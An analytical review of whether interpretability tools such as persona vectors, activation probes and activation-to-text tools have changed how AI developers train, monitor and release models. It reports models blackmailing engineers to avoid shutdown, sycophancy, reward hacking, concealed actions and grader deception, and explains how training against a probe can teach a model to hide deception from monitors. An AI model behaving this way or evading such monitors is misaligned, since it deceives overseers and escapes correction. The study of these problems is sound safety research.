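On datasets it had not seen, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm by the time behavioral tests crossed the same threshold. It also outperformed simpler monitors, including ones that reduced the change in the model to a single number. Harmless training also moves a model, and in two of the four models, training on correct mathematics caused a smaller shift in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice.

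Nghiem and colleagues present the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run proper behavioral tests, and they expect developers would have to recalibrate it for a new model or training method. Most of their runs fine-tuned only a small add-on to the model. When they updated all the parameters, the movement reached its full size within ten steps, so its size no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

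*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found internal signals less dependable. In its experiments, small changes to the surface form of the training data determined whether models became misaligned, and the internal measures did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. Those measures tracked properties of the training updates, such as their direction and size, rather than movement along directions chosen for their meaning, which may explain part of the disagreement.

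### Steering a model during training

Persona vectors also offer a way to train a model on risky data without it absorbing an unwanted trait. Preventative steering adds the trait's direction during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. If the added vector already makes the model act more evil, training puts less pressure on the parameters to change in that direction. Removing the vector then removes the push toward evil. The more obvious alternative is to subtract the direction after training, every time the model runs.

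Working in Anthropic's fellowship program, Chen and Andy Arditi measured the side effects of steering in a September 2025 post, *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Learning new facts can make a model more willing to state things it does not know, so hallucinations usually increase. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. When they steered strongly enough to bring hallucinations back to their original level, steering after training cut accuracy to 37%, while steering during training left it at 79%. Steering during training also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

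MMLU does not measure safety, however. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the method on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and also tested whether the models refused harmful requests. The table shows the results for the hallucination vector. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer on one standard test.

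| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Hallucination trait, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. The change was an improvement, partly because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had badly weakened the models' refusals. The sycophancy vector had small and inconsistent effects. Attack success on the Llama model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while another safety test improved slightly. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these effects.

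The trait remained stronger than in Chen and Arditi's experiment, possibly because Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Each of Tang and colleagues' results also comes from a single run.

The direction of steering matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona during training. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. The result fits the reasoning behind preventative steering, since removing the trait during training pushes the model harder to relearn it. However, the experiment used only one small model and one run per condition.

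### Whether developers have used these methods

Nearly all the evidence for persona vectors comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. OpenAI studied persona features in GPT-4o, which was then widely used in ChatGPT, but the misaligned models were experimental copies that the researchers had deliberately trained on bad data. Wang and colleagues propose an early-warning system but do not describe one in use, and they report no case in which OpenAI removed data or stopped a production run because a persona feature had become more active. Chen and Arditi's post is also a study of methods.

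Developers may have used these tools without saying so publicly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on evaluating training environments and monitoring training data, so persona vectors could fit into a process the company already has. But that monitoring could instead rely on AI models that read transcripts, as other Anthropic monitors do, so the process is little evidence that Anthropic uses white-box methods there.

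Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview uses emotion vectors, SAE features and tools that put activations into words to examine the model's internals while it was misbehaving. This is closer to diagnosis than to choosing training data. In December 2026, Lindsey, who mentored the work on persona vectors, still listed predicting how training will affect a model's alignment as a goal for his team, which suggests that persona vectors had not solved that problem for frontier models.

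### A model withdrawn without looking inside

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how developers handle a bad trait without white-box methods. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

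OpenAI's tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was concerned that the company had deployed a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted.

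The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a launch, and gave more weight to hands-on testing. None of the changes it announced involved a model's internals.

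A sycophancy vector might have helped, and Chen and colleagues built one a few months later. A reading before launch could have supported the testers' impressions with a number. But someone has to name a trait before building a vector for it, and a company that had thought to check for sycophancy could also have written a behavioral test. The formula for scoring data also fits this case poorly, because reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model writes itself, so there is no separate training answer to compare with the model's own. OpenAI's method of comparing features before and after training fits better because it can reveal a trait that nobody thought to name, but researchers would still have had to distinguish sycophancy from every other change in the update.

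### What changed Claude's training

Anthropic has changed how it trains frontier models because of a finding about how training affects character, and that finding came from behavioral experiments. In 2025, Anthropic showed that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a remedy by training many versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and comparing their behavior.

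Anthropic's researchers considered three explanations for the behavior. Training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other abilities might have produced it, or safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training data consisted of ordinary chats, and almost none involved a model using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model appeared to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

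The most direct remedy, training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, a situation nothing like the test. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger made from scenarios like the test. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

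Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably also helped, and in one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to existing training environments helped too, even though the tasks did not require the tools. Anthropic has since used methods from this work to train its production models, and it credits them, along with other improvements, for better alignment since Claude Opus 4.5.

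In the explanation that Kutasov and colleagues favor, as in OpenAI's account of emergent misalignment, a model slips into a character it learned in pretraining. But they tested the idea by changing the name of the AI in the scenario. When it was called something other than Claude, the model misbehaved considerably more often, which suggests that safety training had attached good behavior to one particular character. Measuring how far the model's activations moved toward another persona might have shown the shift more directly, but the name change was enough to guide the choice of training data.

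The experiments are also relevant to the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model and Haiku 4.5 were the only production models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its own tests for this kind of misbehavior. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. In the experiments, training on such scenarios lowered the test score without reducing misbehavior in a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider the practice risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had already given Anthropic a reason to doubt the model's good scores. They may have contributed to the change in training, but the reasons Kutasov and colleagues give are based on the model's behavior.

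## Probes that watch live traffic

Developers have not reported using persona vectors to choose training data for a frontier model, but Google already uses probes, a simpler white-box tool, in the safeguards that screen requests to Gemini. Anthropic has tested a similar system on real Claude traffic. These probes are the strongest candidate for a counterexample to the skeptical claim because choosing safeguards is one of the decisions interpretability was meant to inform.

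Both systems target misuse, meaning requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Models trained to refuse such requests still answer some of them, so developers add monitors that check requests, answers or both. The most obvious monitor is another language model, but having one read everything can be very expensive.

### From an activation to a probability

A linear probe can turn the dot product of an activation a and its weights w into a probability of harm:

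p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If w is the direction for harmful intent from the three-number example, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and b is −2, then the activation (2, −1, 3) gives 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, which the sigmoid converts to 0.83. The activation (1, 4, 0) gives 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, which it converts to 0.20.

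A monitor that may have to interrupt an answer must judge it while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes that Anthropic made to its probe for this purpose. The first was to average the score w · a + b over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd word does not trigger the probe.

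The second change addressed the fact that training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% on that shared opening. The researchers instead gave most of the weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could rate a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. Each change made the probe better at catching attacks, and the two together worked best.

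The probe needs so little extra computation because it reads activations the model already computes to answer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch, and even a small one with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

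### What a cascade saves

A probe doesn't have to be very accurate if a better classifier checks what it flags. In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second stage that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so developers can make the first stage oversensitive.

Anthropic's earlier cascade used a language model at both stages. The first cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange was:

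1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so most of the compute went into screening traffic that was nearly all harmless. Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of traffic:

0 + (0.055 × 1) = 0.055

This is about an eighth of the earlier cost, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. They compared four versions of the safeguard, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

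| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Production requests refused | Serious failures per 1,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Very few customers are trying to build a weapon, so most of these refusals are probably mistakes. The paper emphasizes that 0.05% is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier system. But in the paper's comparison, the version with the probe refused slightly more requests than the two versions just before it. The probe's main benefit was reducing compute.

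The safety figures are based on small counts. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the probe-based system and found one serious vulnerability, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence that the saving did not weaken the safeguard, but weak evidence that the probe strengthened it.

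A comparison of the classifiers' mistakes gives better evidence of that. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, even though the probe used far less compute. Nanda had argued that a layer of defense is worth having if it misses different things from the others, and the probe seems to. The researchers chose how to weight each pair using the same attacks they tested it on, which makes the results look a little better than they should, but weighting the probe and the classifier equally worked nearly as well.

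Anthropic ran the final system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Out of every 10,000 requests, the probe alone screened about 9,450 and passed the other 550 to a second classifier. The system marked 5 of the 10,000 for refusal. This was a shadow deployment, in which a new safeguard normally processes real requests without affecting the replies. It shows that the system was ready for use, but is weaker evidence that the system had already changed what users received.

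### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

Google's case is clearer on that point. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are harder to detect than weapons questions because security professionals and ordinary programmers write prompts very similar to attackers'. Google DeepMind's probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's probe read every layer and also judged the answers.

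Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, then tested on prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. An ordinary linear probe, which averages its scores over every token, missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%.

Averaging fails on long inputs because it dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that each score 5, while every other token scores −1. In a 40-token prompt the average is 2 and the probe fires, but in a 900,000-token prompt the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request.

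One alternative is to use the highest score instead of the average. The researchers' MultiMax design computes several scores for each token, keeps the highest value of each across the prompt, and adds them together. It missed almost no long attacks but raised too many false alarms. One version that kept 20 scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. False alarms become more likely as prompts get longer because each token is another chance for a high score. If one harmless token in a million scores high by accident, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a 900,000-token prompt has a chance of about 59%.

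The researchers chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short harmful passage still stands out but a single stray token does not.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
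| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, ten-token averages | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy many users. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

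The selected probe performed almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and a cascade combining the two performed better than either alone. The cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends uncertain cases to Flash. Error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. A cascade costing about one-fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide and most overlap.

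The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that an AI model had newly disguised. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. No method did best on every test set, which is a reason to use several layers of safeguards.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "have informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes" in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Google itself thus reports that it monitors a frontier model with a method that reads the model's activations. Without that method, it would have had to accept weaker monitoring or run a language model on far more traffic, which the researchers say could double the cost of serving a request. Either would have been a different decision about how to monitor the model, so the deployment refutes the white-box claim.

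These probes don't contradict the claim that interpretability has never changed a release decision, because developers were choosing how to guard models they were going to offer anyway. Anthropic, for example, began testing its probe two months after Sonnet 4.5 went on sale, so the system cannot have been a condition of the model's release.

### A cheap rival that reads text

Probes may not keep their cost advantage. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude returns a brief verdict with the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

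This also reuses computation, because the servers still hold the results of processing the conversation. Suppose a conversation is 10,000 tokens long, the instruction and verdict add 100 tokens, and the model has 27 billion parameters, so it needs about 54 billion operations per token. The assessment then takes roughly 5.4 trillion operations, compared with about 80 trillion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier that reads the whole conversation and about 4 billion for the probe.

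On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that it also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They expect self-assessment to improve as the models do. A probe must be retrained for each new model, because it reads numbers that have meaning only inside that model.

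The two methods suit different jobs. Self-assessment comes after the answer, so it is better for finding abusive accounts than for stopping an answer in progress. It also depends on the model reporting honestly, which is reasonable to assume when the danger is the user but not when it is the model itself.

### Monitoring the model itself

Anthropic has also begun to build monitors for that second danger. The production monitors that Lindsey describes use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. They are meant to catch misaligned behavior that the model's written reasoning does not reveal, but his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

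That caution contrasts with the misuse system, in which a probe alone clears about 94% of traffic. The difference is probably due to how well developers can check each kind of monitor. For misuse, Anthropic has thousands of recorded attacks, graders who can score whether an answer was harmful, and paid testers looking for gaps. For hidden motives, there are almost no confirmed examples to train a monitor on, and nobody can look up what the model was really aiming at. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants better probes for deception and scheming, but it has found significant conceptual problems with simple approaches. A monitor that developers cannot check this way can still serve as an extra alarm, but it would not justify removing another safeguard.

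Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, is a middle case because it is common enough to study. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports rates of 50–96% for three leading open models on three benchmarks, using a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. The researchers used difference in means on simple invented coding examples to find a direction in the models' activations that accompanies the behavior. One of the internet texts that activated it most described computer chips designed to be fast only during speed tests, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, not just a quirk of the code. Their probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and tested only open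 models, so this is evidence that such monitoring can work, but not that a frontier developer relies on it.

### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

A skeptic can accept that Google uses probes but deny that interpretability deserves the credit. In a guide to the field's methods, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique" and points out that it "teaches us very little about how AIs work". A probe works like a spam filter that takes a model's activations as input instead of words.

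Both January papers support this view, because they describe ordinary machine learning aimed at a test score. Anthropic's researchers trained their probe to imitate a text classifier's judgments and got the best results by giving it every layer at once. They did not need to know where the model represents the idea of a dangerous request or how it uses that idea. Google DeepMind also had AlphaEvolve, an AI system, rewrite the probe's design about 2,500 times and keep what scored well. The resulting design performed about as well as the selected probe, and some of the late programs had comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" that the researchers found hard to understand.

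The history of probes also supports the skeptic's case, though less clearly. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016 to study a network's internal workings, specifically what information its layers contain. But the method is older than most attempts to trace circuits in language models and does not depend on their results. Sparse autoencoders, which did come from the reverse-engineering program, performed worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent.

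Kramár and colleagues list "interpretability" among their paper's keywords, and several of them belong to the DeepMind team that abandoned full reverse-engineering. That team does not classify misuse probes as mechanistic interpretability, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Whether probes count as interpretability matters because of what researchers promised. Probes do not fulfill a promise that developers would understand their models well enough to make better decisions, but they modestly fulfill a promise that access to a model's internals would give developers something they could not get from its text, since probes are far cheaper to run than text-based monitors and make different mistakes.

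With this answer, the skeptic can keep the reverse-engineering claim but not the white-box claim, which covers any method that uses a model's internals, however simple. A skeptic who excludes probes for being too simple is now making a claim about understanding instead.

### Why training against a probe can spoil it

If a probe can detect deception, a developer might want to penalize the model during training whenever the probe fires. Most researchers who work on this consider it risky, because training may lower the probe's score without removing the deception. Using the probe only to monitor a finished model avoids this risk, since the model isn't being trained against the probe.

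In the three-number example, the probe's weights are (0.6, 0, 0.8), so the second number doesn't affect its score. The activation (2, −1, 3) scores 3.6. Training could teach the model to produce (0, 3.6, 0) in the same situation, and teach its later layers to read the second number instead. The probe's score would then fall to zero, but the model would still have all the information it had before. If deception was earning rewards, this change keeps those rewards and avoids the penalty, so training may favor it over honesty. The developer also loses the probe as evidence, because a low score could come from an honest model or from one that represents deception elsewhere.

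Astral Codex Ten makes this argument without an experiment, and adds that penalizing a concept after training may lead a model to use related concepts instead. Google DeepMind's team takes a similar view of methods that use a model's internals to influence its training, writing that "sufficient gradient-descent pressure breaks them". The team is most optimistic about gentle interventions that push a model toward one of two solutions it could easily learn. Neither January paper tests the problem. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that both concern misuse, so they leave open whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to evade probes.

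Suppressing a concept can also remove something useful. According to Alexander's account of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when the model took overly aggressive actions. When it suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive. The features were apparently part of thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". A developer who penalized the model for representing risk could have trained away its caution.

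Goodfire proposes a safer use, in which developers use the probe to find faulty training environments and then fix them. Repairing an impossible task or an easily fooled grader removes the reason to cheat, and the model gains nothing by hiding the signal. Goodfire also suggests pausing runs when the probe detects a hack in progress, but this is riskier during training. If caught runs earn nothing while undetected ones still earn a reward, training favors the kinds of cheating that the probe misses. This pressure is weaker than that of a direct penalty, but it acts in the same direction.

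## What developers' release documents rest on, and what their silence shows

Google uses its probes to guard a model it had already chosen to offer. To find out whether a finding about internals has ever affected the choice to offer a model, we can look at the documents in which developers justify such choices. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It covers the models Anthropic had by July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat stronger model for internal use.

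Anthropic assesses three threats: models that cause harm on their own initiative, models that automate AI research, and models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. For the last two, the company mostly needs to know what its models can do, which it can test directly. In one test, models try to diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would diagnose about 85%. Reading a model's activations adds little information to such a score unless the model is failing on purpose. Interpretability should matter most for the first threat, misalignment.

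### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. Anthropic adds that such understanding might take "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". A model that schemes without any visible effect on its answer would still count as misaligned. So the report is about what happens inside the model, but the evidence is mostly about what models write and do.

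The company divides the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, it reasons as follows:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It then supports the terms with eight claims, expressed in words such as "low" and "unlikely" rather than numbers, so nobody can calculate how much the total would change if one piece of evidence were missing.

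| Claim | Stated strength | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models lack strong covert capabilities | Strong ones are "unlikely" | Poor scores on tests of hidden reasoning and concealment |
| 2. Harm from known misalignment | Low | Bad behavior so far mostly served the assigned task |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment across many situations | Very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, the training process and the alignment assessment |
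| 4. Harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular situations | Low, with less confidence | Similar evidence, which is weaker for rare situations |
| 5. Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | Likely | Monitoring, security and the number of attempts a model would need |
| 6. Safeguards would limit harm from unknown misalignment across many situations | Somewhat likely | Largely Claim 1 |
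| 7. The eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic studied are enough | Sufficient | Anthropic's own search for other routes |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone plants deliberately | Low | Planting it unnoticed is hard, and few people would want to |

Anthropic concedes that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. For example, it often argues that it would have noticed a certain kind of misalignment by now, which is convincing only if models cannot hide that misalignment. But a model that recognized a test of its ability to conceal things could fail deliberately, and its score would look like genuine inability.

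Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the report's claims one by one and mentioned evidence from internals only when discussing whether models deliberately fail these tests. He thinks the results from NLAs, tools that translate activations into text, give some reassurance that they do not. White-box evidence therefore supports the report's most important claim where behavioral evidence is weak.

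The overall conclusion would probably have been the same without the NLA results. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, which it had found by searching transcripts, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". But Claim 8 alone puts the risk at "low", as Mowshowitz points out, so even excellent evidence from internals could not have justified a lower rating. Without the NLA results, the rating would have been higher only if Anthropic had stopped believing Claim 1. Anthropic already lists the chance that models have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks among the report's limitations, so it was not treating the NLA results as decisive.

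### Monitoring and training in the report

Claim 5 depends on catching misbehaving models, and Anthropic's main internal monitors do this by reading text. One Claude model checks the output of most employees' sessions. Another checks a 25% sample of sessions in common coding tools where a model might take a consequential action. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers review about 50 of the remaining cases by hand each week. Mowshowitz notes that the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two tests it also threw out most of the real problems.

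This monitoring works less well if training has distorted what models write. Anthropic disclosed that mistakes had exposed models' written reasoning to the reward calculation in about 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards instead of reasoning that reveals its aims, and Anthropic believes that the mistakes substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview. The disclosure supports developing white-box monitors more than it supports the claim that Anthropic already depends on them.

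The report also describes a change in the training of Mythos 5, a frontier model. A bug in one dataset taught an early version to misbehave as well as to report misbehavior. The harm Anthropic reported was behavioral. In tests, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been at a similar stage to continue bad behavior that someone had written into the start of its answer. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the bad data.

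Anthropic also checks for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power. It has a Claude model answer a long questionnaire about each environment, including whether the task favors gaining influence or resources. Researchers have proposed using persona vectors for this kind of screening, but Anthropic's check relies on a model reading the task.

### Interpretability in other reports

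Interpretability was more prominent in Anthropic's reports from earlier in the year. The February risk report had a section titled "Exploratory interpretability investigations", while none of the headings for the eight claims in August mentions interpretability. This may only be a difference in organization, because the alignment assessment behind Claim 3 can include interpretability work.

The report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, also from February, gives a better idea of how much the evidence mattered. METR's (2026) review of it restated Anthropic's four general arguments, one of which was that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. The assessment combined simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use, and tests by outside organizations.

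Anthropic also had to explain why it trusted these results when Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized tests. In a passage quoted by the brokerage Upstox on its news site, the company cited its improved tests, the model's behavior in pilot use, and its "complementary use of interpretability tools". It thought these were enough to keep evaluation awareness from hiding important problems. Interpretability is therefore one of three stated reasons for trusting the tests, but the other two are behavioral, and the word "complementary" suggests a supporting role. The passage does not show that Anthropic would have judged the model differently without interpretability.

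The examples from other developers also rely on behavioral evidence. Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro included its interpretability team's search of transcripts, while the probes appeared in a separate research paper. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach left out activations, but it was not written to justify a release. These documents have different purposes, so they are a poor basis for ranking how much each company relies on interpretability.

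### A pledge to use interpretability in audits

Anthropic has pledged to make interpretability part of its alignment assessments. Anthropic (2026) lists each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, introduced the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the roadmap is a public list of specific goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

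The August report sets out four steps that Anthropic plans to complete by the time AI doubles the pace of AI progress, a deadline defined by capability rather than a calendar date. One step is to carry out systematic alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and attacks designed to test Anthropic's auditing methods.

Anthropic's models may already have reached that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. If they had, the interpretability pledge was due before the August report came out.

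It would still be hard to tell whether Anthropic had kept the pledge, because the wording sets no standard for "meaningfully". An audit in which a white-box finding stopped a release would satisfy it, but so could an audit with an NLA description of a problem that transcripts had already revealed. On April 2, Anthropic announced that it had met two other roadmap goals, to launch several ambitious security projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Those goals are easier to judge because it is clear whether a project has begun.

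The policy page's entries through late May contain no verdict on the interpretability goal. Anthropic reported progress on the four steps in August, but Mowshowitz calls it marginal. A more testable goal would be for Anthropic to report how many problems in each audit were found only by white-box methods, and what it did about them.

### Why Anthropic held models back

Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reported that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei said Anthropic had been waiting for stronger cyber safeguards and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

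Anthropic attributed the delay to what the models could do for attackers, not to a sign of hidden goals. In April, it acknowledged that Mythos Preview would sometimes take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively concealed what they did. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. It also had a worrying white-box finding about this model, a case in which NLAs revealed internal activity that referred to misleading a grader, but it did not give this as the reason for the delay.

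White-box methods could still have affected the release date. If the new safeguards included probes like those Anthropic had tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then probes helped make the general release possible. Interpretability would then have a second way to influence a release, by providing a safeguard that lets a developer offer a model it would otherwise withhold. To refute the release claim, Anthropic would have to say that it used probes for this purpose and that text-based safeguards would not have been ready or good enough by June.

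Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too specialized for the public, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Before its staff could use the model widely, Anthropic held a short formal review, mostly discussions among key people, and began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. The evidence for such early reviews comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints. A practical obstacle to using white-box tools in these reviews is that researchers may not have an NLA ready for the newest checkpoint.

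Eadicicco reported that the pause on general releases of more advanced models, which Amodei announced on November 30, was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Weak interpretability could be part of the reason, since a company that cannot see clearly inside its models has grounds to wait. But a pause made because interpretability showed too little would be almost the opposite of the case skeptics say is missing, in which an interpretability finding changes a decision.

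In October, Amodei replied to a critic by listing nine pro-safety choices from the past year that had been commercially costly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the list, which includes the Mythos delay, strict biological safeguards, support for California's AI safety law, a clash with the Pentagon, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. None of the nine was a decision to withhold or retrain a model because of a white-box finding. This is good evidence that Anthropic made no costly decision of that kind, but weaker evidence against inexpensive ones, such as correcting a dataset early in training, because Amodei chose examples for their cost.

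### How much silence should count

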